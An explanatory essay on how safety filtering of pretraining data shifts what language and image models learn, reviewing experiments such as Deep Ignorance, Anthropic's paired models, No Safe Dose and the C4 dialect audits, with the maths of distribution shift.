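# How safety filtering of pretraining data shifts the rest of what a model learns, and whether reweighting can repair it

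## How a safety filter changes the training data

Pretraining data filtering removes unwanted material from a body of text or images before a developer first trains an AI model on it. Developers use it to keep models from learning to produce pornography, graphic violence or abuse, and more recently to keep them from learning about dangerous subjects such as the engineering of pathogens. Removing material, whether harmful or harmless, also changes the proportions of what remains, and a model learns from those proportions as well as from individual items. Researchers disagree about how large this effect is, whom it harms and whether anything can repair it.

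Pretraining is the first stage of building a model and uses the most data. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text, while an image generator learns from pictures and their captions. Pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The company Reflection, for example, pretrained its language model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), which is more text than anyone could read. In post-training, which follows, developers use smaller, selected datasets and human feedback to make the model useful and to teach it to refuse harmful requests.

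### Why developers filter before training

A refusal learned in post-training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) argues that a little further training can often remove protections added late in training, while undoing a stringent pretraining filter often takes much more computing. In describing the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, OpenAI reasoned similarly that a developer can always teach a model something later but will find it much harder to make the model forget.

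The industry has since broadened its aim from filtering offensive content to limiting dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) groups data filtering with methods that prevent models from having knowledge that could enable harm. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists it as one of five current safeguards against chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber misuse.

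Filtering is less consistent in practice than these documents might suggest. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most language-model developers still rely on simple rules, such as lists of web addresses and swear words, that catch a small amount of harmful text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the filtering described into eight types. They found no mention of any of these types in the reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, among others. Reflection removed sexual content and personal data from Beam's corpus but left filtering tailored to individual harms for future models.

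### Word lists, classifiers and pipelines

A word list takes the least computing of any filter because it only requires looking up strings, so a developer can run one over hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted language models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They had a large language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents, then flagged every document in their corpus that contained two or more of those terms.

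However, a single word is a poor guide to what a sentence means. Stranisci and Hardmeier searched ordinary web pages for terms from a list derived from Hatebase, a vocabulary of hate speech. The five most frequent matches included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". A filter of that kind would flag a line from a history of abolition for containing "slave" and a wedding announcement for containing "married to".

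A classifier is a small model that gives each item a score for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold and discards every item that scores above it. To build the classifiers for DALL·E 2, OpenAI wrote a specification of violent and sexual imagery, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, and then had people label more images that were hard for the classifier. Recall is the fraction of the harmful material that the filter catches, and precision is the fraction of the removed material that is harmful. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision.

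OpenAI deliberately favoured recall. Its filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule. Even quite a good classifier removes mostly harmless items when harmful ones are rare. Suppose 1% of a corpus is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of that while wrongly flagging 4% of the rest. It removes 0.99% of the corpus correctly and 3.96% by mistake, so four fifths of what it discards is harmless.

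Two classifiers may also flag different text as harmful. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's study, one toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged. Both have been used to clean well-known training corpora.

A two-stage pipeline aims to combine the low compute of a word list with the accuracy of a classifier. The list flags suspicious documents, and the classifier reads only those and returns the harmless ones to the training data. O'Brien and colleagues applied the word list with and without the classifier to the data for annealing, a short final phase of pretraining on selected material. The list alone removed 9.36% of the documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, restoring nearly half of the flagged documents, and used less than 1% of the compute that training took. For the much larger main phase, they preferred to remove too much rather than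 too little, so they used only the word list, which removed 8.42% of documents. The classifier can restore documents that the list wrongly flagged, but it can't catch harmful documents that contain none of the listed words, because it never receives them.

### The size of the change

Some notation makes the side effect exact. Let $p(x)$ be the original distribution, meaning the share of item $x$ in the corpus before filtering, and let $s(x)$ be the keep probability, the chance that $x$ survives. The filtered distribution is then

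$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,s(x)}{E[s]}$$

where $E[s]$ is the average keep probability over the whole corpus. Dividing by it makes the shares add up to one again. OpenAI offers a toy case: half of a dataset is cats and half is dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The average keep probability is 0.375, so the cats' share becomes 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.375, or two thirds. The filter has deleted half the cats and cats have become more prominent.

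A generative model lowers its loss by matching the distribution of its training data, so a model trained on filtered data moves towards $q$ and learns from it how common things are.

How far apart are $p$ and $q$? An ordinary threshold filter either keeps an item or drops it, so $s(x)$ is 1 or 0. Say it drops a fraction $r$ of the corpus. One standard measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The dropped items had a combined share of $r$ and now have none, which contributes $r$ to the sum. Each surviving item grows by the factor $1/(1-r)$, and those gains also add up to $r$. Half of $2r$ is $r$, so

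$$TV(p,q) = r$$

The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over $q$ of the logarithm of $q(x)/p(x)$. Every surviving item has the same ratio, $1/(1-r)$, so

$$KL(q\,\|\,p) = -\ln(1-r)$$

For a filter that removes 5% of the data, the total variation distance is 0.05 and the divergence is about 0.051. Both are small. The total variation distance is also the largest amount by which the share of any category can change, so no category in the corpus can gain or lose more than five percentage points. (In the other direction, $KL(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite, because $q$ gives no weight at all to items that $p$ includes, and this limits what any later reweighting can do.)

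A five-point ceiling is no protection for a group that starts with one point. Take a group that makes up 1% of the corpus, and suppose 40% of its items fall inside the 5% that the filter removes:

| | Share before | Removed (% of corpus) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 1.00% | 0.40% | 0.63% |
| Everything else | 99.00% | 4.60% | 99.37% |

The group's share has dropped by 37%, while everything else has lost less than 5% of its items and gained slightly in share. In general, if the filter removes a fraction $r_G$ of group $G$, the group's share is multiplied by $(1-r_G)/(1-r)$, here 0.60/0.95. The two distances depend only on $r$, so they don't reflect these differences between groups. They would still be 0.05 and 0.051 if a developer removed 5% of the documents at random, or removed the entire group and drew the other 4% of deletions from elsewhere.

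Reflection found the same arithmetic in real data, though with quality filters rather than safety filters. The company tested a standard set of quality rules on the science, code and mathematics web pages it had selected for Beam. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each subject. Together those losses equal about 13% of the unique tokens in Beam's final mixture, but that total doesn't show that three subjects would have lost most of their web text.

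### Three causes of collateral shift

Collateral shift is any change in the data or the model beyond the loss of what the filter targets. It has three causes, which require different remedies.

The classifier may make more mistakes on text by or about some groups than others. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, cite two early studies in which removing toxic text from training data marginalized dialects and mentions of minority identities. Bengio and colleagues also point to cultural bias in content moderation and note that whether a passage is harmful depends on its context.

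Alternatively, the classifier may be right, and the content it targets may be more common among some groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the occupations of people named in sentences that the harm filters flagged. For men, the flagged occupations resembled those in the unfiltered text. For Western women, the most frequent was "pornographic actor", which was not among their five most common occupations in the whole sample. Even an error-free filter for sexual content would remove many of those sentences and so reduce women's share of the corpus.

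A group's removal rate mixes these two causes together:

$$r_G = h_G\,t_G + (1-h_G)\,f_G$$

Here $h_G$ is the fraction of the group's items that are harmful, $t_G$ is the filter's recall on them, and $f_G$ is the rate at which it flags the group's harmless items. A 40% loss could come from a group with no harmful items and a false positive rate of 40%, or from a group that is 40% harmful and a perfect classifier. Distinguishing these cases requires human labels on a sample of the removed items. A better classifier would correct the errors in the first case but would not change the fraction of harmful items in the second. OpenAI suspected both causes when its filters removed more images of women than of men, but did not determine how much each contributed.

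The remaining cause is the training budget. Developers usually fix the amount of training in advance, so other material replaces whatever a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, which required slightly more than one pass over the filtered corpus. If a filter removes a fraction $r$ of the data and the remaining material fills the gap evenly, each remaining item's share is multiplied by $1/(1-r)$, an increase of about 5% when the filter removes 5%.

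Real training mixtures rarely use every source the same number of times. Reflection repeated Beam's code 2.32 times on average and used only 0.71 of a pass over its multilingual web text. Developers therefore choose what replaces the filtered material, even if they don't do so deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues chose deliberately in one model's annealing phase, filling the gap with documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the proportion of scientific text stayed about the same.

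### Ways of measuring the shift

Researchers can measure a filter's effects in the data or in the trained model. The quickest method is to count keywords in the data before and after filtering. OpenAI did this with its image captions and found that "woman" had become 14% rarer and "man" 6% rarer. The count took minutes on a dataset of hundreds of millions of images. But someone has to pick the keywords by hand, so the method can only find shifts that somebody already suspected, and it misses anything in an image that the caption leaves out.

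Removal rates by group are closer to $r_G$. Stranisci and Hardmeier matched names in samples of about 100,000 web documents each to a database of 10.8 million people that records gender and origin, then calculated what fraction of each group's mentions a filter would remove. They could identify group membership only for people notable enough to be in the database, so the rates leave out people mentioned by pronoun, nationality or job instead of by name. The database is also skewed towards men and Westerners. Removal rates also don't measure whether filtering changes the resulting model.

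For that, a developer can measure loss on held-out text, which is how badly the model predicts passages that were not in its training data. Loss picks up small changes, but its average over all the test text has the same weakness as the two distances above. If loss rises by 10% on a group that makes up 1% of the test text, the average rises by only about 0.1%. Reporting loss separately for each group avoids this problem. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn protein sequences, then scored viral and non-viral proteins separately. If a developer sets the test text aside after filtering, it comes from $q$, so the test will not reveal what was removed from $p$.

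Developers quote benchmark scores most readily as evidence, but these scores cover only subjects for which someone has written a test. A model could become much worse at understanding a dialect and still score the same on school mathematics. Models can also sometimes find the right answer to a multiple-choice question through shortcuts in the wording, so O'Brien and colleagues built stricter versions of their biology test.

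Generated samples show what a user would get. OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced mostly men and the filtered copy almost exclusively men. A handful of samples proves little, and how informative they are depends on the prompts. This comparison is persuasive because the unfiltered copy makes it possible to separate the skew caused by the filter from the skew already in the data. Training that copy requires a second pretraining run, which is very expensive for the largest models.

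### Four views of the side effect

One view is that safety filtering has only small side effects. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found no systematic loss of quality from filtering, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no damage to their language models' unrelated abilities. Another view, supported by Stranisci and Hardmeier's counts, is that a small average effect hides losses that fall on particular people, especially women. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI gave the remaining items unequal weights in training so that the filtered data would resemble the original. Others propose removing less in the first place, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to do this by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

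## The view that filtering costs little outside its target

The argument for this view starts from the fact that a web corpus repeats most of what it contains. Thousands of pages explain the French Revolution, so a model that loses one page in twelve can still learn the same facts from the others. Far fewer documents cover specialised science. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning technical facts because such facts are precise and come from a small part of the corpus. A filter aimed at them could then remove nearly every source for the target while removing only some of the sources for everything else.

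The direct test is to train the same model with and without the filter. O'Brien's team and a team at the AI company Anthropic did this with language models, and *No Safe Dose* reports a similar comparison for image generators. All three found little or no damage outside the filter's target.

### A language model without biothreat text

O'Brien and colleagues trained a baseline model with 6.9 billion parameters on unfiltered data, which consisted of 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of annealing data. Half of the annealing data was more web text, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions with answers. They then trained models with the same architecture and settings on filtered versions of this data.

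Their final word list had 6,178 terms. To keep it specific, they dropped any term if less than 40% of its appearances in their biology papers were in papers about the target. Some broad terms remained, including "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". They used only the list to clean the web text for both of their main filtered models. The models differ in how the team filtered their annealing data. The "strong filter" again used only the list, while the "weak filter" also used the classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT that the team had trained further on about 198,000 labelled documents.

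To measure the target, they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that experts wrote as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Its questions cover harmless topics close to the dangerous material, such as how researchers use viruses to carry genes into cells. The team found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also found 405 questions that three other language models could all answer without seeing the question, and removed them, leaving 868. For a separate completion version with 1,076 questions, the model never sees the options side by side, and its choice is the answer it rates most probable as a continuation of the question.

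They used four standard benchmarks for everything else. MMLU is an exam in 57 subjects, from law to physics. PIQA tests common sense about everyday objects. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it picks the plausible continuation of a situation.

| Score (%) | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat proxy, multiple choice | 42.97 | 33.99 | 35.37 |
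| Biothreat proxy, completion | 36.34 | 26.77 | 24.44 |
| MMLU | 44.92 | 44.82 | 43.21 |
| PIQA | 76.44 | 76.88 | 75.73 |
| LAMBADA | 47.08 | 54.05 | 47.29 |
| HellaSwag | 55.75 | 55.78 | 55.90 |

Both filtered models did about as well as guessing on the completion questions. The weak filter changed the MMLU score by a tenth of a point.

These results are more impressive given how much harmless text the filter removed. The team had Llama 3.3, a large language model from Meta, classify about 75,000 web documents that the word list had flagged. By the counts in their appendix, it put only 8,538 of them, or 11%, in the target category, even though they had instructed it to treat borderline cases as harmful. For another of their models, the team removed a flagged document only if the classifier gave it at least a 50% chance of belonging to the target. This cut the share of web documents removed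 from 8.42% to 0.94%, which is also about 11% of what the list alone removed. So roughly 7.5% of the pretraining documents may have been harmless text that the list removed by mistake.

Even with the classifier's help, the weak filter removed some plainly harmless documents from the annealing data, including a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. In a blog post about the work, O'Brien and colleagues say they were surprised that removing so much benign text did so little harm, and that the work led them to think developers more often filter too little than too much.

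Filtering barely changed the average score on the general benchmarks when LAMBADA is left out. The unfiltered baseline averaged 59.0% on the other three, the weakly filtered model 59.2% and the strongly filtered model 58.3%. With LAMBADA included, the weak filter appears to have improved the average from 56.05% to 57.88%, but nearly all of that gain comes from LAMBADA, which is volatile. The baseline's LAMBADA score fell from 63.03% to 47.08% during annealing, with no safety filter involved.

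Most of the performance lost to the strong filter was on MMLU, where the model's score fell by 1.7 points. Scores from other versions suggest that the drop was a real effect. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that trained the models, lists scores for 15 of the 18 versions in its model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. Among those without post-training safeguards, both models whose annealing data went through the word list alone lost 1.7 to 1.8 points, while the three whose annealing data also went through the classifier lost 0.1 to 1.0. The difference is plausible because the annealing data was rich in scientific papers, many of which the word list removed, while the weak filter put benign ones back.

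But the noise is about as large as the effect. Before annealing, the model with the most heavily filtered web text scored 43.46% on MMLU, the unfiltered model 42.80%, and a more lightly filtered model 41.04%. There is no obvious reason for light filtering to hurt a model when heavy filtering does not. The suite has only one model for each setting, so the variation between repeated training runs is unknown. Filtering could plausibly cause a real loss of about a point on MMLU, or no loss at all.

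O'Brien and colleagues divided MMLU into two parts to see which subjects the filtered models did worse on. One part contains 53 of the 57 subjects and excludes biology. The other contains high-school and college biology, which is harmless knowledge they wanted to keep. They left virology and medical genetics out of both parts because these overlap too much with the filter's target. They show the results as bars without printed values and describe the effects on general performance as minor. Their stronger conclusion, that filtering caused no apparent net degradation, covers only abilities outside biology.

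Readers also cannot work out the biology score from the MMLU total. If every subject counted equally and high-school and college biology each fell ten points, the total would fall by only 0.35 points, well within the noise. The exact figures in the table are therefore poor evidence about biology, the harmless subject most at risk, though they are good evidence about law, history and physics taken together.

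Another of the team's tests gave more encouraging results for biology. The team had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers about the target. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but came close to the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. This is a weakness in filtering as a safeguard, but it also suggests that the filtered models lacked particular facts and still understood biology well enough to read a technical summary and answer questions about it.

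Filtering's side effects also look small compared with those of circuit breaking, a post-training alternative that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes the target subject. EleutherAI reports that applying circuit breaking to the unfiltered model lowered its score on HellaSwag, a benchmark unrelated to biology, from 55.75% to 50.50%. A variant with extra training lowered it only to 54.92%, and neither main filter lowered it. A developer who wants to suppress this knowledge has to accept some side effects, and filtering's are not obviously worse than circuit breaking's.

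All of this evidence comes from benchmarks. The filter's mistaken removals were more common in some topics than others, and many were documents about the COVID-19 pandemic. O'Brien's team found that non-technical discussion of the pandemic's economic and social effects, such as a news report about oil prices during the Omicron wave, was a common false positive in the web data. A model trained on the filtered data may know less about how people lived and worked in 2020 and 2021. That gap would hardly change the scores in the table, because MMLU dates from 2020 and none of the other three tests covers recent history. The team acknowledges that removing so much data may affect a model in unpredictable ways that standard benchmarks don't cover.

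### Anthropic's paired models

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic with the wider target of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained a small language model on labelled examples to score every document for harmfulness, and removed those above a threshold. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. Otherwise the filtered model could have scored lower simply because it had less training.

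At the threshold they selected, accuracy on the weapons-related questions of WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. They call this a reduction of 33%, which may look odd for a fall of 2.9 points. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing will still get 25%. Chen's team counts only what lies above that level:

$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}=\frac{5.8}{8.7}\approx 0.67$$

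The filtered model lost 33% of the original's advantage over guessing. This is a fair way to score a multiple-choice test, but dividing by an advantage as small as 8.7 magnifies any error. If the margins of 0.4 are standard errors, the true reduction could easily be anywhere from about 28% to 39%.

The tests of harmless abilities covered MMLU as a whole, its chemistry and biology questions, and mathematics. They also included perplexity on prose and code, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. None of these measures showed a significant drop in performance at the selected threshold. With more aggressive filtering, the damage appeared mainly in chemistry and biology. Mathematics scores were erratic, worse at some thresholds and better at others.

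The experiment has an advantage over benchmarks alone because perplexity responds to small changes that never alter a multiple-choice answer. Still, "no significant drop" means only that any drop was too small to distinguish from chance. With a margin of 0.4 points on each of two accuracy scores, only a difference above about 1.1 points would be significant. If the harmless tests were about as precise as the weapons test, a loss more than a third as large as the effect on the target could have gone unnoticed. Chen and colleagues also selected this threshold from several, so chance may have made the result look slightly better than it is.

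More importantly, they don't publish the model's size, beyond calling it medium, or the share of the data they removed. A filter might leave other abilities intact because it is accurate or because it removes very little, and the modest effect on the target fits either explanation. They read a sample of the flagged documents and found that these matched the harmful content they were targeting. This is some evidence that the filter is accurate, but it doesn't show how much harmless text was removed across the whole corpus.

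A classifier's accuracy seems to be weak evidence of how its filter will affect a model, whether on the target or on anything else, so it's worth training models to find out. In their trial on synthetic documents, the most accurate classifier was a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions. But when they added it as a second step after the small classifier, the filtering failed, and the resulting pretrained model did slightly better on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

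Anthropic's arithmetic is also useful for interpreting the scores of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The weak filter removed 50% of the baseline's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice proxy questions and 0.5% on MMLU, which is a very favourable trade. The strong filter removed 42% on the proxy questions and nearly 9% on MMLU. The MMLU loss was 1.7 points, but the baseline was only 20 points above chance, so the loss isn't negligible if it is real.

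These results may not hold for larger systems. O'Brien's team stopped training once the baseline reached about 50% on the public WMDP-Bio test, and used the rest of their budget for filtering experiments. On the full version of that test the baseline scored 53%, against 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with far more training. A stronger model has learned more rare facts, so it could lose more when a filter removes many of the documents that contain them. It may also need fewer mentions to learn a fact, which would reduce the loss. Neither experiment shows which effect is larger. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed the agreement between the two teams, which had used different methods, but found it hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. He called for more public research and was especially keen to study how the effects of filtering change with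 scale.

### Image generators trained on seven mixtures

For image generators, the claim that filtering is harmless rests on more general measures of quality than language benchmarks, which at least test many subjects. *No Safe Dose*, the most careful experiment of this kind, trained one design of generator, with 1.2 billion parameters, on seven datasets that differed in size and in the share of unsafe images. A safety classifier, LlavaGuard, had flagged 96,000 of the paper's 7.94 million images, or 1.2%, for content such as nudity, violence or self-harm. One dataset excluded all the flagged images, another kept them, and others duplicated them to reach higher shares. Each model produced 10,000 images, nine tenths of them from prompts chosen to elicit unsafe content.

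| Training images | Unsafe in training | Unsafe outputs | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 16.6% | 28.1 |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 20.6% | 27.9 |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 25.5% | 28.0 |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 26.4% | 27.7 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% | 26.3 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% | 26.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% | 26.5 |

Filtering reduced unsafe outputs from 20.6% to 16.6%. The researchers repeated both training runs with four more random seeds each, and the averages were similar, at 21.8% without filtering and 17.7% with it. They attribute part of the remaining 16.6% to the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers, which other developers had already trained on web data. When they substituted an encoder designed to suppress unsafe concepts, unsafe outputs fell to 9.6%. For harmless prompts, every model produced about 1% unsafe images,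 whatever its training data.

The quality measure in the last column is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, the researchers had each model illustrate 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of photographs with descriptions. An image-recognition network then turned every generated image, and every real COCO photograph, into a long list of numbers that represents its visual features. FID treats each collection as a cloud of points and measures how far apart the clouds are:

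$$FID = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average feature lists of the real and the generated images, so the first term compares the centres of the clouds. $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix, so the second term compares the clouds' shapes. Two clouds with the same centre and shape have an FID of zero.

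The filtered and unfiltered models scored almost the same on all three measures. FID was 28.1 with filtering and 27.9 without. CLIPscore, which rates how well an image matches its caption, was 0.261 with filtering and 0.260 without. ImageReward, which predicts human preferences, was −1.226 with filtering and −1.191 without. The filtered model ranked last of the seven on both FID and ImageReward, but by such small margins that its rank probably means nothing. The researchers conclude that safety filtering does not measurably reduce quality.

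These measures may not be sensitive enough to detect the effects of filtering. When the researchers cut the training set from 7.94 million images to 100,000, keeping the unsafe share at 1.2%, FID improved from 27.9 to 26.5. Since removing 99% of the images didn't worsen FID, it is unlikely to show the effect of removing about 1%.

An appendix contains a more sensitive comparison, which uses features from a different network, DINO, on the images from the mostly adversarial prompts. On this measure, the distance nearly doubled with the smallest dataset, from 36.4 to 71.1, which the researchers interpret as a loss of variety. The filtered model scored 33.1, slightly better than the unfiltered one. This is much better evidence than FID that filtering did no general damage.

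The filtering was also mild. Removing 1.2% of a dataset can't change any category's share by more than 1.2 percentage points, and OpenAI removed about four times as much for DALL·E 2. A different filter would have removed different images, since three other safety classifiers agreed with LlavaGuard on only 62% to 70% of a sample of the training images.

The images came from other AI systems, FLUX and Midjourney. The paper notes that developers of such systems often filter sexual material from their training data, so the corpus may already have been filtered indirectly. A scrape of the open web would contain more explicit images, and more borderline ones that a classifier could get wrong. The experiment is therefore a good test of removing the last 1% of unsafe images from a fairly clean collection, but weaker evidence about the first, much larger cut to a web scrape.

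One of the paper's main findings gives some support to critics of filtering. The researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of 7.94 million and into a dataset of one million. Unsafe images made up 20.6% of outputs with the larger dataset and 26.2% with the smaller one, so their share of the training data mattered, not their number. If generators respond to the share of nudity and violence in their training data, they presumably respond to the share of harmless content too. A filter that removes images of women more often than images of men would then change how often the model draws women, even if millions of images of women remained.

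The quality scores in the main text would probably not reveal this, because none of them is specific to images of women or any other group. FID combines every feature of 30,000 images into one number. Captions written for existing photographs usually mention who is in them, so they seldom leave open whether the model should draw a man or a woman. OpenAI found its skew with the prompt "a ceo", which doesn't specify gender.

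## The view that the losses fall on particular people

Scores on a general benchmark barely change when a filter removes a third of what a small group has written. To look for such losses, researchers compare removal rates by dialect, gender, identity or region. They have mostly studied filters for obscenity, toxicity and low quality, and have found large differences between groups for some of them. There is less evidence that models trained on the filtered data work worse for the groups that lose more text.

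### The word list behind C4

The best-known audit is of C4, a public corpus of English web pages on which Google trained its T5 language models. C4's builders took an April 2019 snapshot of the web and dropped every page containing any word from a public list of obscene terms, originally used to keep those terms out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this step to examine what the list had removed.

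The list cut the number of pages by 7.6%, from 395 million to 365 million, but it cut the number of tokens by 21%, because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430.

Dodge and colleagues sorted pages by dialect with a statistical model that earlier researchers had built from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. The model estimates how likely a text is to be in African American English, a Hispanic-aligned variety, a White-aligned variety, or something else. The word list removed 42% of the pages that the model classified as African American English and 32% of the Hispanic-aligned ones, but only 6.2% of the White-aligned ones. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were White-aligned and 0.07% were in African American English.

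They also searched for 22 patterns of words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each pattern, they computed the pointwise mutual information between mentioning the group and being removed, which equals $\log(r_G/r)$, where $r_G$ is the group's removal rate and $r$ is the average rate. Words for sexual orientation, such as "gay" and "bisexual", scored highest.

When the researchers grouped 100,000 removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into clusters that were mainly sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the list correctly removed most of the pages mentioning lesbians,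 many of which were presumably pornography.

The dialect figures have a different weakness, which is that the model used to identify the dialect often mislabels pages. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) ran the same model on C4 again and counted 447,032 pages of African American English without the word list and 280,604 with it. That is a loss of 37%, fairly close to the original 42%. The study also had three native speakers with training in linguistics judge 1,054 of the texts. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the model scored as 50–60% likely to be in it, but in only 23% of those it scored above 90%. Many of the texts without such features were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne, so some of the pages in the 42% were probably hip-hop lists of this kind.

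I doubt that clutter explains the whole difference. Deas and colleagues also used a second model that detects 17 grammatical constructions, such as the missing verb in "he running". All 17 were less common after filtering with the word list. The list also changed which constructions were most common, so it may have affected some speakers of the dialect more than others.

### Two studies of detoxified models

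Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained on C4 would perform poorly on text by and about these groups, but didn't train one to check. Two other teams tested models in the same year, but only one of them filtered pretraining data.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, took a finished model, GPT-2, and made it less toxic in four ways. They trained it further on harmless comments, steered its choice of words with two different methods, or had it write ten continuations and kept the least toxic. They then measured its perplexity on tweets:

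$$PPL=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The exponent is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

The test measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English, versions of the same tweets in African American English, and non-toxic tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity rose most on the last two sets. With one steering method, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. The other method had an adjustable strength. At the strongest setting, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on African American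 English as on White-aligned English, compared with about three times as high in the original model.

That last number is weak evidence about data filters, because this method changes the probability of every word as the model writes. Further training on harmless comments is the closest of the four methods to a data filter, but even there GPT-2 had already learned from unfiltered text. Xu and colleagues' explanation does apply to data filters. People who label comments for toxicity often don't know African American English and mistake harmless uses of it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words for them appear in toxic comments more often than elsewhere. A classifier trained on these labels will give high scores to the dialect and to the identity words, whether a developer uses it to steer a model or to clean a corpus.

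In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind scored every page of C4 with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the pages that remained after filtering at each of three thresholds.

| Highest toxicity score allowed | Pages kept | Loss on least toxic pages | Loss on most toxic pages | Loss on Wikipedia text |
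|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |

Filtering raised loss most on toxic text, as intended. To look for other effects, the team compared each filtered model with the unfiltered one on the same passages. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering, but their loss increased the most. The unfiltered model was already worse on tweets in African American English than on White-aligned tweets, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77 (perplexities of about 252 and 118), and filtering widened the gap.

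Average quality ratings gave little sign of this. Human raters found the filtered models' writing almost as grammatical, comprehensible and relevant as the original's.

These results come closest to showing what critics of filtering claim, but the filters were unusually harsh. Perspective's score is meant as the probability that a text is toxic, and only 0.6% of C4 scores 0.5 or more. Even the mildest of the three filters removed about 25 times that many pages. By comparison, OpenAI removed about 5% of its images for DALL·E 2, and O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of their web documents. Welbl and colleagues show the differences between groups only in charts, so it's hard to estimate how large they would be with filters of ordinary strength. C4 had also already been filtered with its word list, so even the "unfiltered" model was trained on filtered data.

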